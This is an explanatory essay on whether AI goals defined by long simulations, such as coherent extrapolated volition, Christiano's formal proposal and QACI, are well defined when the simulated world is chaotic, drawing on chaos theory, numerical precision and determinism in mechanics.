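# Is a Goal Defined by a Long Simulation Well Defined When the Simulated World Is Chaotic?

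## What is a goal defined by a simulation?

A simulation-defined goal is a goal specified as the output of a described simulation, whether or not anyone runs it. The idea comes from research on artificial intelligence (AI), where nobody knows how to write down, in full and in advance, what a very capable machine should aim for. A designer can instead describe a process that would work this out, such as a person thinking for a very long time in good conditions, and tell the machine to pursue whatever that process would produce at the end. The machine has to act on its best beliefs about how the process would turn out, but it does not have to carry out the process.

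One such instruction might be "maximise the number that this program would print after a billion years." The program contains a detailed model of a human being, a supply of computing power, and a readout, which is the rule that turns the simulation's final state or history into a goal. It could instead contain a model universe, started from its first moment. Many systems that obey exact laws magnify small differences exponentially, so two runs that begin almost identically soon have little in common. If the simulated world is one of these systems, "the number that this program would print" might not refer to any one number, even though the instruction seems exact.

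The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the wider family of such ideas indirect normativity. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Indirect normativity* describes it as an attempt to specify an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Some versions leave those conditions vague, while others specify them in enough detail to amount to a program. The question about chaos applies mainly to the detailed versions.

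### Simulated deliberation

The oldest and loosest of the proposals is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). It starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred decides on box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. His volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

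That extrapolation is short and uncontroversial. Yudkowsky then poses a much harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and is asked what the code of a friendly AI should look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education, new skills, and views on moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky uses the term "dynamic" for the process that leads from the present Fred to that answer. It takes in knowledge of Fred's brain state and other facts, such as the location of the diamond, and outputs a judgement of what Fred would want.

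Coherent extrapolated volition applies this to everyone at once. It is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish to be, and had grown up further together. The last condition requires the extrapolation to include social life, because a person who made every decision alone in a padded cell would become someone else. The readout tests for agreement, and the AI acts where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly coincide. It needs less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards one narrow future.

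Yudkowsky saw that such a process might not have a single outcome. "Different Everett branches of Fred would not write identical code," he writes, referring to the parallel histories in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. His definition counts wishes only "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges", and he wanted the AI to stop and call a programmer, or shut down safely, if humanity's volition proved "too chaotic to extrapolate". He uses "chaos" more broadly than the technical term, to cover both unpredictability, which he calls "spread", and self-contradiction.

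Yudkowsky does not specify a program to run, though. He thought it hopeless to write the dynamic with ordinary programming skills and expected that the AI would have to learn how to extrapolate. So there is not yet a specific simulation whose output we could ask about.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012) tried to specify a goal defined by a simulation. His definition has a model of a human, an environment for that human to work in, and an output.

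The human model, H, is based on high-resolution data about a real person, such as brain imaging. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes H as the simplest system that would match those data. "Simplest" means roughly the shortest when written as a computer program, so finding H would require a brute-force search through an astronomical number of candidate programs. The definition only requires that the search has a result, so nobody needs to perform it.

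The environment, T, is a terminal connected to a computer with unlimited memory and running time. T is easy to specify exactly, using either the textbook definition of a Turing machine or a formal specification of a programming language such as Python with unlimited memory. H, the simulated person, sits at the terminal and can run any program. Christiano expected H to begin by making the surroundings pleasant and then create a community to share the work. Its members might be copies of H, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed by simulating whole worlds like Earth. The community could take as long as it liked to work out what should be done.

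The output is a single number, the utility value, which the agent in the real world tries to make as large as possible. H and T take no input from outside, so the number is a fixed mathematical fact, like the millionth digit of pi, and it is not obvious how an agent could raise it. The agent's conduct is meant to be linked to the number through simulations that the community runs. With unlimited computing power, the community's members can model worlds like ours, find the agent inside them, watch what it does, follow its reasoning, and return a high number if they approve. An agent that understands this knows that its conduct is correlated with the number, although it cannot send the community a message.

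Such a definition can fail even without chaos. If H starts a calculation that never finishes and cannot interrupt it, the process returns nothing, so there is no utility value to maximise. A fixed time limit of, say, a million years per calculation could prevent this, but Christiano wanted the simulated people to eventually be free to run calculations of any length, which rules out such a limit.

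Christiano wrote of his proposal in the abstract, "I don't think it's an adequate solution to the AI control problem." He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise specification of a goal to meet the "not terrible" bar, meaning that it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an agent pursued it without caveats.

He later replaced the definition in work on how to get AI systems to report what they know. His main reason was that an AI could be capable enough to acquire power but unable to reason about such an abstract definition of utility. A lesser reason was that the old version depends on hypothetical humans in very strange circumstances, who might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. The newer version defines utility through questions that a power-seeking AI should find easy, because they combine ordinary predictions about people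 with predictions about the future that the AI would need anyway. These people live in the real world under the protection of their AI, and each can delegate the decision to someone a little further along. Ideally, none of them could tell from their surroundings that they were the ones deciding the utility function.

Neither of his reasons is about chaos, though the lesser one is close, because it implies that the answer depends on the conditions in which people think. The replacement does not obviously remove the problem, because early accidents could also affect where a long chain of delegation ends.

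### A simulated universe

Leake and Persson developed QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval, at the alignment group Orthogonal and published the mathematics in 2023. QACI starts with a set of possible world-states and a rule that computes later states from earlier ones. The rule is a universal quantum Turing machine, an idealised quantum computer that can run any quantum algorithm, so given the right starting tape it runs the physics of our own universe. Nobody has to know which tape that is, because the formula covers every possible starting tape and assigns each a weight.

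The formula must next locate our own place in the modelled histories. Before they launch the AI, its builders store a long, unique string of bits, called the question, on a computer. They also keep two large files of observations, one from before the question and one from after it, and the formula searches the modelled histories for world-states that contain all this material. Computer files are not marked in a complete physical state of the universe, so the search works through pairs of programs. One program in each pair extracts the string from a world-state, and the other rebuilds the world-state with a different string in the same position. Simple and fast pairs count for more. Where several world-states fit, the formula gives priority to those closest in time. This guards against anyone who later plants copies of the string to capture the search.

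The formula then sets up a counterfactual by replacing the stored string with a message of the same length, for instance "return a good scoring of actions" followed by padding, and the modelled universe runs on from there. People find the message, think about it, and eventually store a reply. The formula identifies the reply by a signature computed from the message, using a function designed to require a lot of computation, so that stray data and replies to other messages do not match. It then evaluates the rest of the reply as mathematics, which must produce a function that gives each action open to the AI a score between 0 and 1. This mathematics can refer back to the message's location, so the people answering can put further questions to themselves and use the results. Once the formula has combined the scores from all the candidate universes, the AI outputs one action that it expects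 to score highly, and halts.

The readout is much more elaborate than Christiano's, and it has more places where a small physical difference could matter. If someone stores a reply with one wrong symbol, the reply may not evaluate to anything. Leake, who explains the plan in a companion dialogue, still insists that the scoring function is definite. The program behind it takes no input, and its "true result is fully predetermined", which is meant to stop the AI from tampering with it. The AI cannot compute the history of a universe, so it would have to make reasonable guesses about that history.

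Of the three, only QACI specifies a simulation of physics from the outset. The deliberation happens inside that simulation, because the modelled universe contains people who read and think. Christiano's definition runs a mind and a computer, and the mind simulates physics if it decides to simulate worlds, which it more or less has to do to judge an agent in one of them. Coherent extrapolated volition is about deliberation and social interaction, and Yudkowsky does not say at what level of detail to model either.

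They also differ in how long they run. A QACI universe must run for nearly fourteen billion years before it reaches the question, and the reply then has no deadline. A state n steps ahead gets a weight proportional to 1/(n + 1)², so doubling a long wait cuts the weight to about a quarter. Christiano's process has no time limit, and he has described it as code that would produce the utility value if run for a "(very, very) long time". Yudkowsky measures an extrapolation by its "distance" rather than by time. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, and he gives distant results less weight, particularly when they recommend some positive action.

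### States, trajectories and chaos

To say what could go wrong in such long runs takes a few ideas from the study of dynamical systems, the branch of mathematics that deals with things that change according to a rule. The state of a system is everything about it at one moment that bears on what it does next. For a set of planets this means their masses, positions and velocities, and for a computer it means the contents of its memory and processor. A law is deterministic if the present state fixes every later one. The sequence of states that a system passes through from one starting state is its trajectory. Under a deterministic law each starting state has exactly one. (The quantum rule in QACI is an exception of a sort, since it leads from one world-state to a weighted collection of later ones.)

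Chaos is bounded deterministic motion in which nearby trajectories separate exponentially fast on average. The definition requires bounded motion because exponential separation can also occur in orderly systems. If a number keeps doubling, for example, two nearby starting values move apart exponentially as both grow towards infinity. Chaotic trajectories stay within a limited region, so they are repeatedly stretched apart and folded back.

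While the gap between two trajectories is still small, it grows on average as

gap at time t ≈ (gap at the start) × e^(λt),

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. A system with many variables has many such exponents, one for each independent direction in which its state can vary, and the largest soon dominates. The Lyapunov time is 1/λ, the time in which a small gap grows by a factor of e, or about 2.72. After ten Lyapunov times the gap is some 22,000 times as large as it was, and after a hundred the factor has 44 digits.

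One of the simplest chaotic rules doubles a number between 0 and 1, then subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more. Suppose one trajectory starts at 0.3 and another at 0.3000001.

| Step | From 0.3 | From 0.3000001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3000001 | 0.0000001 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.2001024 | 0.0001024 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.9048576 | 0.1048576 |
| 22 | 0.2 | 0.6194304 | 0.4194304 |
| 23 | 0.4 | 0.2388608 | 0.1611392 |

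The gap doubles at each step, so the Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, about 0.69 per step, and the Lyapunov time is about 1.44 steps. For the first ten steps the two trajectories are practically the same. By step 22 they are far apart, and at step 23 the gap shrinks because it can't grow any further. From then on, knowing where one trajectory is tells you very little about where the other is.

In any chaotic system, specifying the starting state to one more decimal place delays divergence by only about 2.3 Lyapunov times, which is a little over three steps under the doubling rule. Calculating the thousandth value to within 0.1 would require knowing the starting number to about 302 decimal places. A system with a Lyapunov time of one day, run for a million years, would require about 160 million decimal places.

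The result also depends on the machine that does the arithmetic. In exact arithmetic, the trajectory from 0.3 cycles through 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 forever. An ordinary computer stores 0.3 as the nearest binary fraction with 53 significant digits. Doubling pushes these digits out one by one, and after 54 steps none are left, so the computer's trajectory lands on 0 and stays there. This total collapse is peculiar to the doubling rule in binary, and most chaotic simulations go wrong less visibly, but it shows that the same rule and stated starting number can give different outputs in exact arithmetic and on a computer.

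How much this affects the goal depends on the readout. If the readout is whether the value at step 22 is above one half, the two trajectories in the table give opposite answers, so a difference in the seventh decimal place reverses the goal. If the readout is instead the average over a very long run, a small change at the start would hardly ever matter, because the exact cycle from 0.3 averages one half and so does the trajectory from almost any other starting number. The computer's version gets stuck at 0, so even its average is wrong.

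A final number from Christiano's community and the text of a reply in QACI both look more like the value at step 22 than like an average, because each is one event at the end of a long history. An early reader of Christiano's proposal pointed out that the simulated person has to build a world from nothing, so the first few decisions would shape the later ones and might change the person's character. The same reader granted that the result could still be good enough. Careful people may also reach the same conclusion by many different routes, in which case the readout would not depend on which route they took.

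Christiano's H comes from a set of measurements of one brain. If the technicians had started the scan a second later, the data would have been different and H would have started in a slightly different state. After a million simulated years, the community might then return a different number, and an agent that acted on it might do different things with our world. The idea of "what this person would eventually conclude" gives no reason to prefer one scan over the other.

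## What would it take for such a goal to be well defined?

Even if the choice between the scans is arbitrary, Christiano's definition would return a single number with either one. "Well defined" can mean at least five things here, and chaos affects only some of them: that a program has one output, that an equation has one solution, that the answer doesn't depend on arbitrary choices in the calculation, that it matches the world its author had in mind, and that somebody could work it out.

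A very simple goal makes them easier to tell apart. It uses the logistic map, the rule x → 4x(1 − x), which turns a number between 0 and 1 into a number in the same range. The map began as a model of population growth, and it is chaotic, with the same Lyapunov time as the doubling rule. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, 0.9943 and 0.0225. The goal assigns utility 1 if the 1,000th iterate (the value after 1,000 applications of the rule) exceeds 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

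### One program, one output

A program that halts and runs in fixed arithmetic from a stated starting number has exactly one output. Chaos doesn't change this, because it concerns the gap between two trajectories and the program produces only one. Leake calls QACI's scoring function predetermined in this sense, and Christiano's utility value is definite in the same way as long as his process finishes.

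Fixing the arithmetic means specifying the order of operations and the rounding of intermediate results, as well as the number format. Most computers work in double precision, which keeps about 16 decimal digits. Yabuki and Tsuchiya (2013), in *Double Precision Computation of the Logistic Map Depends on Computational Modes*, wrote the logistic map in six ways, such as (4x)(1 − x) and 4x − (4x)x, which are equal in algebra but round at different points. They also compared two modes of the same common processors. One mode rounds every intermediate result to 53 binary digits, and the other keeps 64 until it stores the value. For the map with factor 4, the six formulas fall into two groups, which with the two modes gives four different computations. When they lowered the factor by a single binary digit, all twelve combinations of formula and mode settled into different long-run cycles. The mode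 can depend on the compiler, so defining the goal by "the output of this C program" may leave out a detail that changes the utility from 0 to 1.

Double precision has only finitely many numbers between 0 and 1, so every computed trajectory must eventually repeat. Yabuki and Tsuchiya found that 588 of 1,000 starting values ended up stuck at 0 under one combination of formula and mode, and 52 under another. Hardly any exact trajectories get stuck at 0, and the one from 0.3 never does. *Global Orbit Patterns for Dynamical Systems On Finite Sets*, a 2009 paper with a similar experiment, describes the computed behaviour as "in flagrant disagreement" with that of typical exact orbits. If our goal had depended on the trillionth iterate, the program would still have produced one output, but that output might have reflected only the computer's number format.

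### One equation, one solution

Suppose instead that the author means the exact mathematical rule. Each number has exactly one successor, so the 1,000th iterate is a single real number. There is even a formula for it, which Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?*, credit to the mathematicians Stanisław Ulam and John von Neumann:

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀).

Each step doubles an angle. If we divide the starting angle by π and write the result in binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left. The squared sine exceeds 1/2 when the fractional part lies between 1/4 and 3/4, which happens when its first two binary digits are 01 or 10. So the utility is 1 exactly when the 1,001st and 1,002nd binary digits of arcsin(√0.3)/π differ. The goal has an answer even if nobody knows these digits.

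A simulated world is more likely to follow differential equations, which give the rate at which the state changes, and here uniqueness needs a theorem. The standard one is the Picard–Lindelöf theorem. Take an equation dx/dt = f(t, x) with a given starting state, where f is continuous. Suppose that some constant L satisfies

|f(t, x) − f(t, y)| ≤ L |x − y|

for all states x and y near the start. This is the Lipschitz condition, and it prevents the rate of change from varying too sharply between neighbouring states. The theorem then guarantees exactly one solution for at least a short time. Malament, in *Norton's Slippery Slope*, traces the usual claim that Newtonian mechanics is deterministic to a theorem of this kind.

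The condition guarantees a solution for at least a short time, but that time may end before the readout. For example, the equation dx/dt = x² meets the condition near every starting value, but its solution from x = 1 is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. A readout at t = 2 would therefore be undefined.

The constant L also limits how fast two solutions can separate. The gap between them grows at a rate of at most L times its present size, and a result called Grönwall's inequality, which Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Finite Bodies on Norton's Dome*, prove in a few lines, then gives

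gap at time t ≤ (gap at the start) × e^(Lt).

If the gap at the start is zero, it stays zero, so the solution is unique. We can also keep the later gap below any chosen size by making the starting gap small enough. The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard called a problem well posed when a solution exists, is unique, and depends continuously on the data. Chaotic systems can meet these conditions over any finite time, because the inequality allows the gap to grow exponentially, but no single limit on the starting gap works for all times.

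In our example the margin is tiny. As the starting value moves from 0 to 1, the utility switches between 0 and 1 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times, or about 10³⁰¹. The value 0.3 is not on one of these boundaries, because its iterates are all fractions whose denominators are powers of 5 (21/25, then 336/625), and no such fraction equals 1/2. A small enough change to 0.3 therefore does not affect the utility, but the change must be confined to somewhere around the 301st decimal place or beyond.

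### An answer that survives arbitrary choices

A goal is robust if its answer stays the same when someone varies the step size, the rounding, the coordinates or anything else the author had no reason to fix. Our goal is far from robust in double precision. Cook (2013), in *exact chaos*, compared repeated application of the rule with the sine formula, both on an ordinary computer. The two results agreed at step 40, visibly differed by step 45 and were almost unrelated by step 55. Yabuki and Tsuchiya report that Oteo and Ros compared two ways of writing the rule and found that the difference became as large as the whole range after 50 to 60 steps. As with the doubling rule, each step uses up roughly one of the 53 binary digits, so one would expect differences this large after about 53 steps.

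Checking one calculation against another can also mislead. Escardo, in a 2000 paper on exact arithmetic, ran the map from 0.671875 in single precision, which keeps about seven decimal digits, and in double precision. The runs diverged at around step 24, yet at step 60 they gave 0.935 and 0.929. These values were close only by accident. At step 58 the runs had given 0.195 and 0.803, which are nearly mirror images around 1/2, and the map gives the same result for x and 1 − x.

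More digits solve the problem in this case. Angelidis and colleagues' formula implies that about 303 decimal digits will keep the error below 0.01 for 1,000 steps. In their tests with 500 digits, both the repeated rule and the sine formula stayed within that error for more than 1,650 steps. At such precision, the programmer's choice of formula no longer affects the utility unless the 1,000th iterate falls within 0.01 of 1/2, in which case a few more digits would settle the utility. Whether a goal is robust therefore depends partly on which choices the specification leaves open. Our goal is robust if it requires 310 digits and leaves the order of operations to the programmer, but not if it requires only double precision.

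For differential equations, the integrator's step size is another such choice. Corless (2025), in *Numerical Methods for Chaotic ODE*, solved the Lorenz system, a famous and simple chaotic model with three equations. He used the same solver and starting point twice, with an error tolerance of 10⁻⁸ and then 10⁻⁹. At time 50 the first coordinate was 2.04 in one run and −3.41 in the other, and no decimal digit agreed in any of the three coordinates. A goal that depended on whether the first coordinate was positive would have had a different answer in each run, even though plots of the two runs look the same at a casual glance.

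### An answer about the right world

In the population model, as Escardo explains, a value of 0.45 stands for 45% of the largest population of fish that a lake can hold. Suppose whoever set our goal wants to know whether a real lake will be more than half full after 1,000 generations. A run with 303 digits would have trajectory fidelity to the logistic map, because it would agree with the exact trajectory from 0.3. But we couldn't use it to predict the lake's population. Fish come in whole numbers, so if the lake has room for a million of them, the fraction that is full has at most six decimal places, and weather and disease would change that fraction by far more than one unit in the 300th digit.

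A goal can pass every mathematical test and still not match what its author meant. Conversely, a rough model may give the answer the author wanted if the readout measures something that the neglected details hardly affect. Corless argues that any useful model of the real world must have some properties that are insensitive in this way, since every model leaves out small terms.

Christiano's H stands for a person as x stands for the fish, so the arbitrary choice of scan is a problem of faithfulness. QACI has a similar problem because its observation files do not record the position of every molecule. Many possible histories could therefore contain the same files but lead to different replies. The weighted score is still definite, but it may not be the one its builders intended.

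### An answer somebody could compute

The goal depends only on which side of 1/2 the 1,000th iterate lies, so we don't need the iterate's exact value. No computer could store that value as a fraction, because the number of digits in the denominator doubles at every step and would reach about 7.5 × 10³⁰⁰. One method is to carry a lower and an upper bound through every step. *Computational Complexity of Iterated Maps on the Interval* (2010) studies this method for this family of maps. If both bounds end up on the same side of 1/2, the answer is certain. Otherwise, we repeat the calculation with more digits. Since the exact value is not 1/2, this eventually succeeds.

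It would also be quick. Angelidis and colleagues computed 10,000 steps with 500 digits in about a tenth of a second. They also describe an error-free method that uses exact fractions in a related map and has no limit on the number of steps. This method does not cover a start at 0.3, because it works only for starting points that correspond to fractions in that map, all of which lead into repeating cycles.

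A goal with a threshold can be harder to evaluate. If the exact value had been 1/2, the bounds would have kept closing in on it without ever settling whether it exceeded 1/2. So it may be possible to compute a number to any accuracy but not to compute a yes-or-no answer that depends on it. Escardo points out that even when the computation must eventually give an answer, the precision it needs may be hard to work out in advance or too large to be practical. The example with 1,000 steps is easy because it has one variable and its errors grow at a known rate.

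### Norton's dome

So far the exact law has always fixed one outcome. The best-known case in which it does not is a dome that the philosopher John Norton designed by starting from a textbook failure of the Lipschitz condition and looking for a physical system to match. Norton (2008), in *The Dome*, imagines a point mass that slides without friction on a surface whose height falls by (2/3g)r^(3/2) at a distance r from the top, measured along the surface, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Newton's second law then becomes

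d²r/dt² = √r.

The mass starts at rest exactly at the top. One solution is r = 0 for all time, so the mass never moves. But the mass may also sit still until some time T and then slide off with

r = (t − T)⁴/144.

Differentiating this twice gives (t − T)²/12, which is the square root of r, so the equation holds. T can be any time, and the slide can go in any direction. The Lipschitz condition fails at the top because √r divided by r is 1/√r, which grows without limit as r shrinks to zero.

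This is not caused by chaos, because the different futures have exactly the same starting state. There is no small difference to amplify, and more digits would not help. Newton's laws also do not give probabilities for the different values of T, although *Assigning probabilities to non-Lipschitz mechanical systems* (2020) tries to provide some. A typical integrator would still produce only one of the equation's infinitely many solutions, because it would calculate a force of zero at the top and leave the mass there at every step.

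Philosophers disagree about whether the dome shows that Newtonian physics is indeterministic. Malament answers "It depends", because it is unclear what counts as a Newtonian system. He attributes the problem to the infinite curvature at the top of the dome. On a surface without such a point, the starting position and velocity determine the motion. A mass at the top with any sideways speed, however small, also flies off the surface. One could therefore treat the top as a platform that the mass either leaves at once or never leaves, in which case a mass at rest there stays at rest.

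Others object to the idealisations, such as a point mass or a perfectly rigid surface. Norton replies that ordinary textbooks use these too, and that the dome was always meant to test the theory, not to describe a real object. Anyone who wants to save determinism by adding a law has to say which of the possible motions it selects. Norton had not seen a proposal that did this without ruling out too much or applying only to special cases.

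Chen and Kuo replaced the point with a ball of radius ρ and found that the problem disappears, however small the ball. The centre of the ball travels along a smoother curve than the surface. After moving a small distance q, it has dropped by only about q²/2ρ, so the force on it is roughly proportional to q and the Lipschitz condition holds. A ball exactly at rest on the top therefore never leaves it. The ball is still unstable, and for a radius of one centimetre a small displacement would grow by a factor of e about every 0.03 seconds, but this is ordinary sensitivity to initial conditions, since each starting state has only one future. The ball is a different system from Norton's, but it suggests that anyone who specifies a simulated world can avoid the dome's problem by giving objects some size or by requiring smooth forces.

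### Escape to infinity

Gravity between point masses is not smooth everywhere, because the force grows without limit as two points approach each other. The N-body problem asks how N such masses move under their mutual attraction. If two of them collide, the equations break down. In 1895, the mathematician Paul Painlevé asked whether the equations could also break down without a collision. He proved that this cannot happen with three bodies and conjectured that it can with four or more. Von Zeipel later showed that in any breakdown without a collision, some body must reach infinity in a finite time.

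Jeff Xia found an example with five bodies, which *Understanding the Dynamics of Collision and Near-Collision Motions in the N-Body Problem* (2012) dates to 1992. Two pairs of bodies orbit far apart, and a fifth body moves back and forth between them along a line. Each time it reaches a pair, the two bodies in that pair move closer together, which releases energy and throws the fifth body back faster than before. The trips keep getting quicker, infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, and the distance between the pairs grows without limit. The pairs can keep supplying energy because point masses can get arbitrarily close together. *Noncollision Singularities in a Planar Four-body Problem* (2014) constructs a case with only four bodies.

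There is exactly one trajectory until the breakdown and none afterwards, so if the readout comes later, the goal refers to nothing. Newton's laws also allow the time-reversed motion, in which bodies can arrive from infinity in a universe that was empty a moment before. Malament calls these bodies "space invaders" and argues that whether they make the theory indeterministic depends on whether the number of bodies is a fixed part of the system.

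Starting states that lead to such escapes seem to be extremely rare. *Non-Collision singularities in the Planar two-Center-two-Body problem* (2013) states the conjecture that they have zero measure for any number of bodies above three, which means that a starting state picked at random would have probability zero of being one of them. *A general improbability result for non-collision singularities* (2026) proves a result of this type for escapes that involve subsystems of at most four particles. Even if the general conjecture is true, a starting state chosen by hand could still lead to an escape. Real bodies have a size and cannot move faster than light, so a universe with our physics should not have this problem.

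### Randomness that does not fade

Turbulent fluids are a less contrived case. The Navier–Stokes equations describe a fluid with viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out very small whirls. As the viscosity approaches zero, they become the Euler equations, which can have many solutions from the same rough starting flow. When tiny random forces disturb the fluid, its large-scale motion may stay random even in the limit where both the viscosity and the disturbances vanish. Physicists call this spontaneous stochasticity.

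In ordinary chaos, making the disturbance ten times smaller always delays the divergence of two trajectories by the same amount. In spontaneous stochasticity, the total delay has an upper limit, however small the disturbance. *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024) credits Lorenz with seeing this difference. A rough calculation shows why the limit exists. An error in the smallest whirls spreads to whirls twice their size in about the time a whirl takes to turn over, and in the standard theory of turbulence a whirl half as large turns over in about 0.63 of the time. If we remove errors at smaller and smaller scales, we therefore gain delays of about 1, 0.63, 0.40 and so on, measured in turnover times of the largest whirl, and their sum never exceeds about 2.7.

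*Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice* (Ortiz, Campolina and Mailybaev, 2025) tests the idea in a simplified version of the equations that covers a very wide range of scales. As the viscosity and noise decreased together, individual large-scale motions remained random and their probability distributions from different settings converged, so the limit seems to be one particular random process. Such a random limit does not require chaos. *Spontaneous stochasticity of velocity in turbulence models* (Mailybaev, 2015) studies a model that is not chaotic but has infinitely many solutions in the limit of zero viscosity.

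A simulated atmosphere still has a definite future if the specification gives a positive viscosity, an exact starting state and a definite rule for any noise, because the simplified models are then ordinary equations with one solution each. If the author instead specifies an ideal fluid, or asks for the limit as the small disturbances disappear, there may be no single outcome for the goal to refer to, although there can be a single distribution of outcomes. *Beyond chaos* (2025) concludes that the proper aim in classical dynamics is to forecast probabilities instead of one certain future. This is reasonable advice on forecasting, since nobody can measure every molecule of air, but it does not imply that a fully specified simulation has more than one result.

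### Questions that no general method can answer

Even when the law fixes every step, there may be no algorithm that can answer a question about the whole future. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, showed how to make a single moving particle behave like a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The particle repeatedly crosses a plane, and the symbols on each side of the machine's reading head give the digits of one coordinate of the crossing point. Moving the tape by one place corresponds to stretching one coordinate and squeezing the other, which a finite set of curved mirrors can do by bouncing the particle back to the plane. Each return performs one step of the computation, and the particle passes through a particular patch of the plane when the machine halts.

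Alan Turing had proved that no algorithm can determine, for every machine and every tape, whether the machine will ever halt. So no algorithm can determine, for every starting point, whether Moore's particle will ever reach the patch, even if we know the starting point exactly. Moore extended the result to many other long-run questions, such as whether a trajectory is periodic and whether the system is chaotic.

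Moore contrasts this with a standard chaotic system, which he calls "chaotic, but not complex". To predict such a system many steps ahead, you need many digits of the starting state, but then you just look up the right one. Our goal works like this, since its answer lies in the 1,001st and 1,002nd binary digits of a known number. Moore's particle has no such shortcut, and in general the best anyone can do is run the system and watch. Neighbouring trajectories in his systems typically separate more slowly than exponentially, so the difficulty does not come from chaos. The difficulty does depend on having infinitely many exact digits. Moore admits that his examples are somewhat contrived, although he thought it plausible that three bodies under gravity could be equally complex.

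An undecidable question can still have a definite answer in each case. The particle from a given start either reaches the patch or doesn't, so a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct for that start. But no single method works for every start. A goal that gives utility 1 if a simulated community ever reaches agreement could therefore have a definite value that no general method would find. Replacing "ever" with "within a million simulated years" would make the value computable in principle, provided that each simulated year takes a finite amount of calculation. But the deadline would be another arbitrary choice, since a community that still disagreed in the millionth year might have agreed in the next.

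## How fast do errors grow in a numerical simulation?

A deadline makes an answer computable in principle, but the calculation could still take impractically long if the simulated world is chaotic. The time it takes depends largely on how many digits the computer has to carry.

### The prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, a small error grows on average by a factor of e^(λt), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Suppose a simulation starts with an error ε and we can tolerate an error of up to δ. The simulation is usable until ε × e^(λt) reaches δ, and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

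t ≈ (1/λ) ln(δ/ε).

The logarithm makes the horizon hard to extend, but it also keeps the number of digits manageable. If the variables and the tolerance are both around 1 in size, K correct digits mean an initial error of about 10^(−K), so following a trajectory for a time T takes about

K ≈ λT / ln 10

digits, plus a few more if the final value has to be accurate. For 1,000 steps of the logistic map, λ is ln 2 and the formula gives 301, close to the 303 digits that kept the error below 0.01.

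Most tests of the formula use the Lorenz system, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection:

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = 28x − y − xz, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

The Lorenz system has a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.906, so each extra decimal digit of precision should keep a simulation accurate for about 2.5 more units of time, and double precision, with 16 digits, should keep it accurate until about t = 41. Wang and Li (2014), in *On the relation between reliable computation time, float-point precision*, compared such predictions with experiments on five chaotic systems. In their experiments, a simulation of the Lorenz system with K decimal digits stayed accurate until about t = 2.50K − 4.26, or about 36 for 16 digits. In the Rössler system, where errors grow much more slowly, each binary digit added 9.10 units of time, close to the predicted 9.12.

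A computer makes a new rounding error at every step, but the horizon is not much shorter than a single initial error would give, because later errors have less time to grow. An error made one Lyapunov time after the start ends up 1/e as large as an equal error made at the start, so the earliest errors dominate the total. In Wang and Li's derivation, the later errors affect only the constant (the −4.26 above).

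The inequality behind the uniqueness theorem is far more pessimistic, because it assumes that errors always grow at the fastest possible rate. Kehlet and Logg (2013), in *Quantifying the computability of the Lorenz system*, put this rate at about 33 per unit of time, which would make double precision useless after t = 1.1. Errors actually grow unevenly and sometimes shrink for a while. On average, they grew by a factor of 10^0.388 per unit of time, which still amounts to 10³⁸⁸ by t = 1,000. Lorenz had about six digits in 1963, enough to reach about t = 25 by Kehlet and Logg's estimate. His paper followed the solution to t = 60, so more than half of his trajectory would not have been close to the true solution from his starting point.

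### Three sources of error

Errors enter a simulation in three ways. The starting state may be slightly wrong. The integrator, which replaces continuous motion with small time steps, makes a truncation error because it leaves out part of what happens within each step. And the computer makes a round-off error whenever it shortens a number to fit its memory. Kehlet and Logg fitted all three for the Lorenz system:

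error ≈ [0.5 × starting error + 0.001 × h^(2q) + (0.002 + 0.0005q) × u/√h] × 10^(0.388T).

Here h is the step size, u is the relative size of a rounding error (about 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision), and q measures how elaborate the integrator is. Chaos multiplies all three errors by the same factor.

Smaller steps reduce truncation error but increase round-off error, because the computer rounds more often. In a test up to t = 40 with q = 5, halving the step at first cut the error about a thousandfold. Below a certain step size, round-off error dominated, and each further halving made the error about 40% larger. In double precision, shrinking the step therefore never makes the simulation converge on the true trajectory.

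Extra digits alone are not enough if the integrator is too simple. Liao and Wang cite an estimate that the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, a textbook standard, would need time steps of 10⁻¹⁷⁰, 10,000 digits of precision and about 3 × 10¹⁶⁰ years of computing to reach t = 1,000.

Round-off errors accumulate differently in quantities that chaos does not amplify, such as energy. Two exact trajectories with slightly different energies keep the same energy difference forever, so the small energy errors from each step just add up. If these errors are as likely to be positive as negative, they partly cancel, and the total grows only as the square root of the number of steps. Astronomers call this Brouwer's law. If the errors tend toward one sign, the total grows in proportion to the number of steps, and after a million steps it is a thousand times larger than under Brouwer's law.

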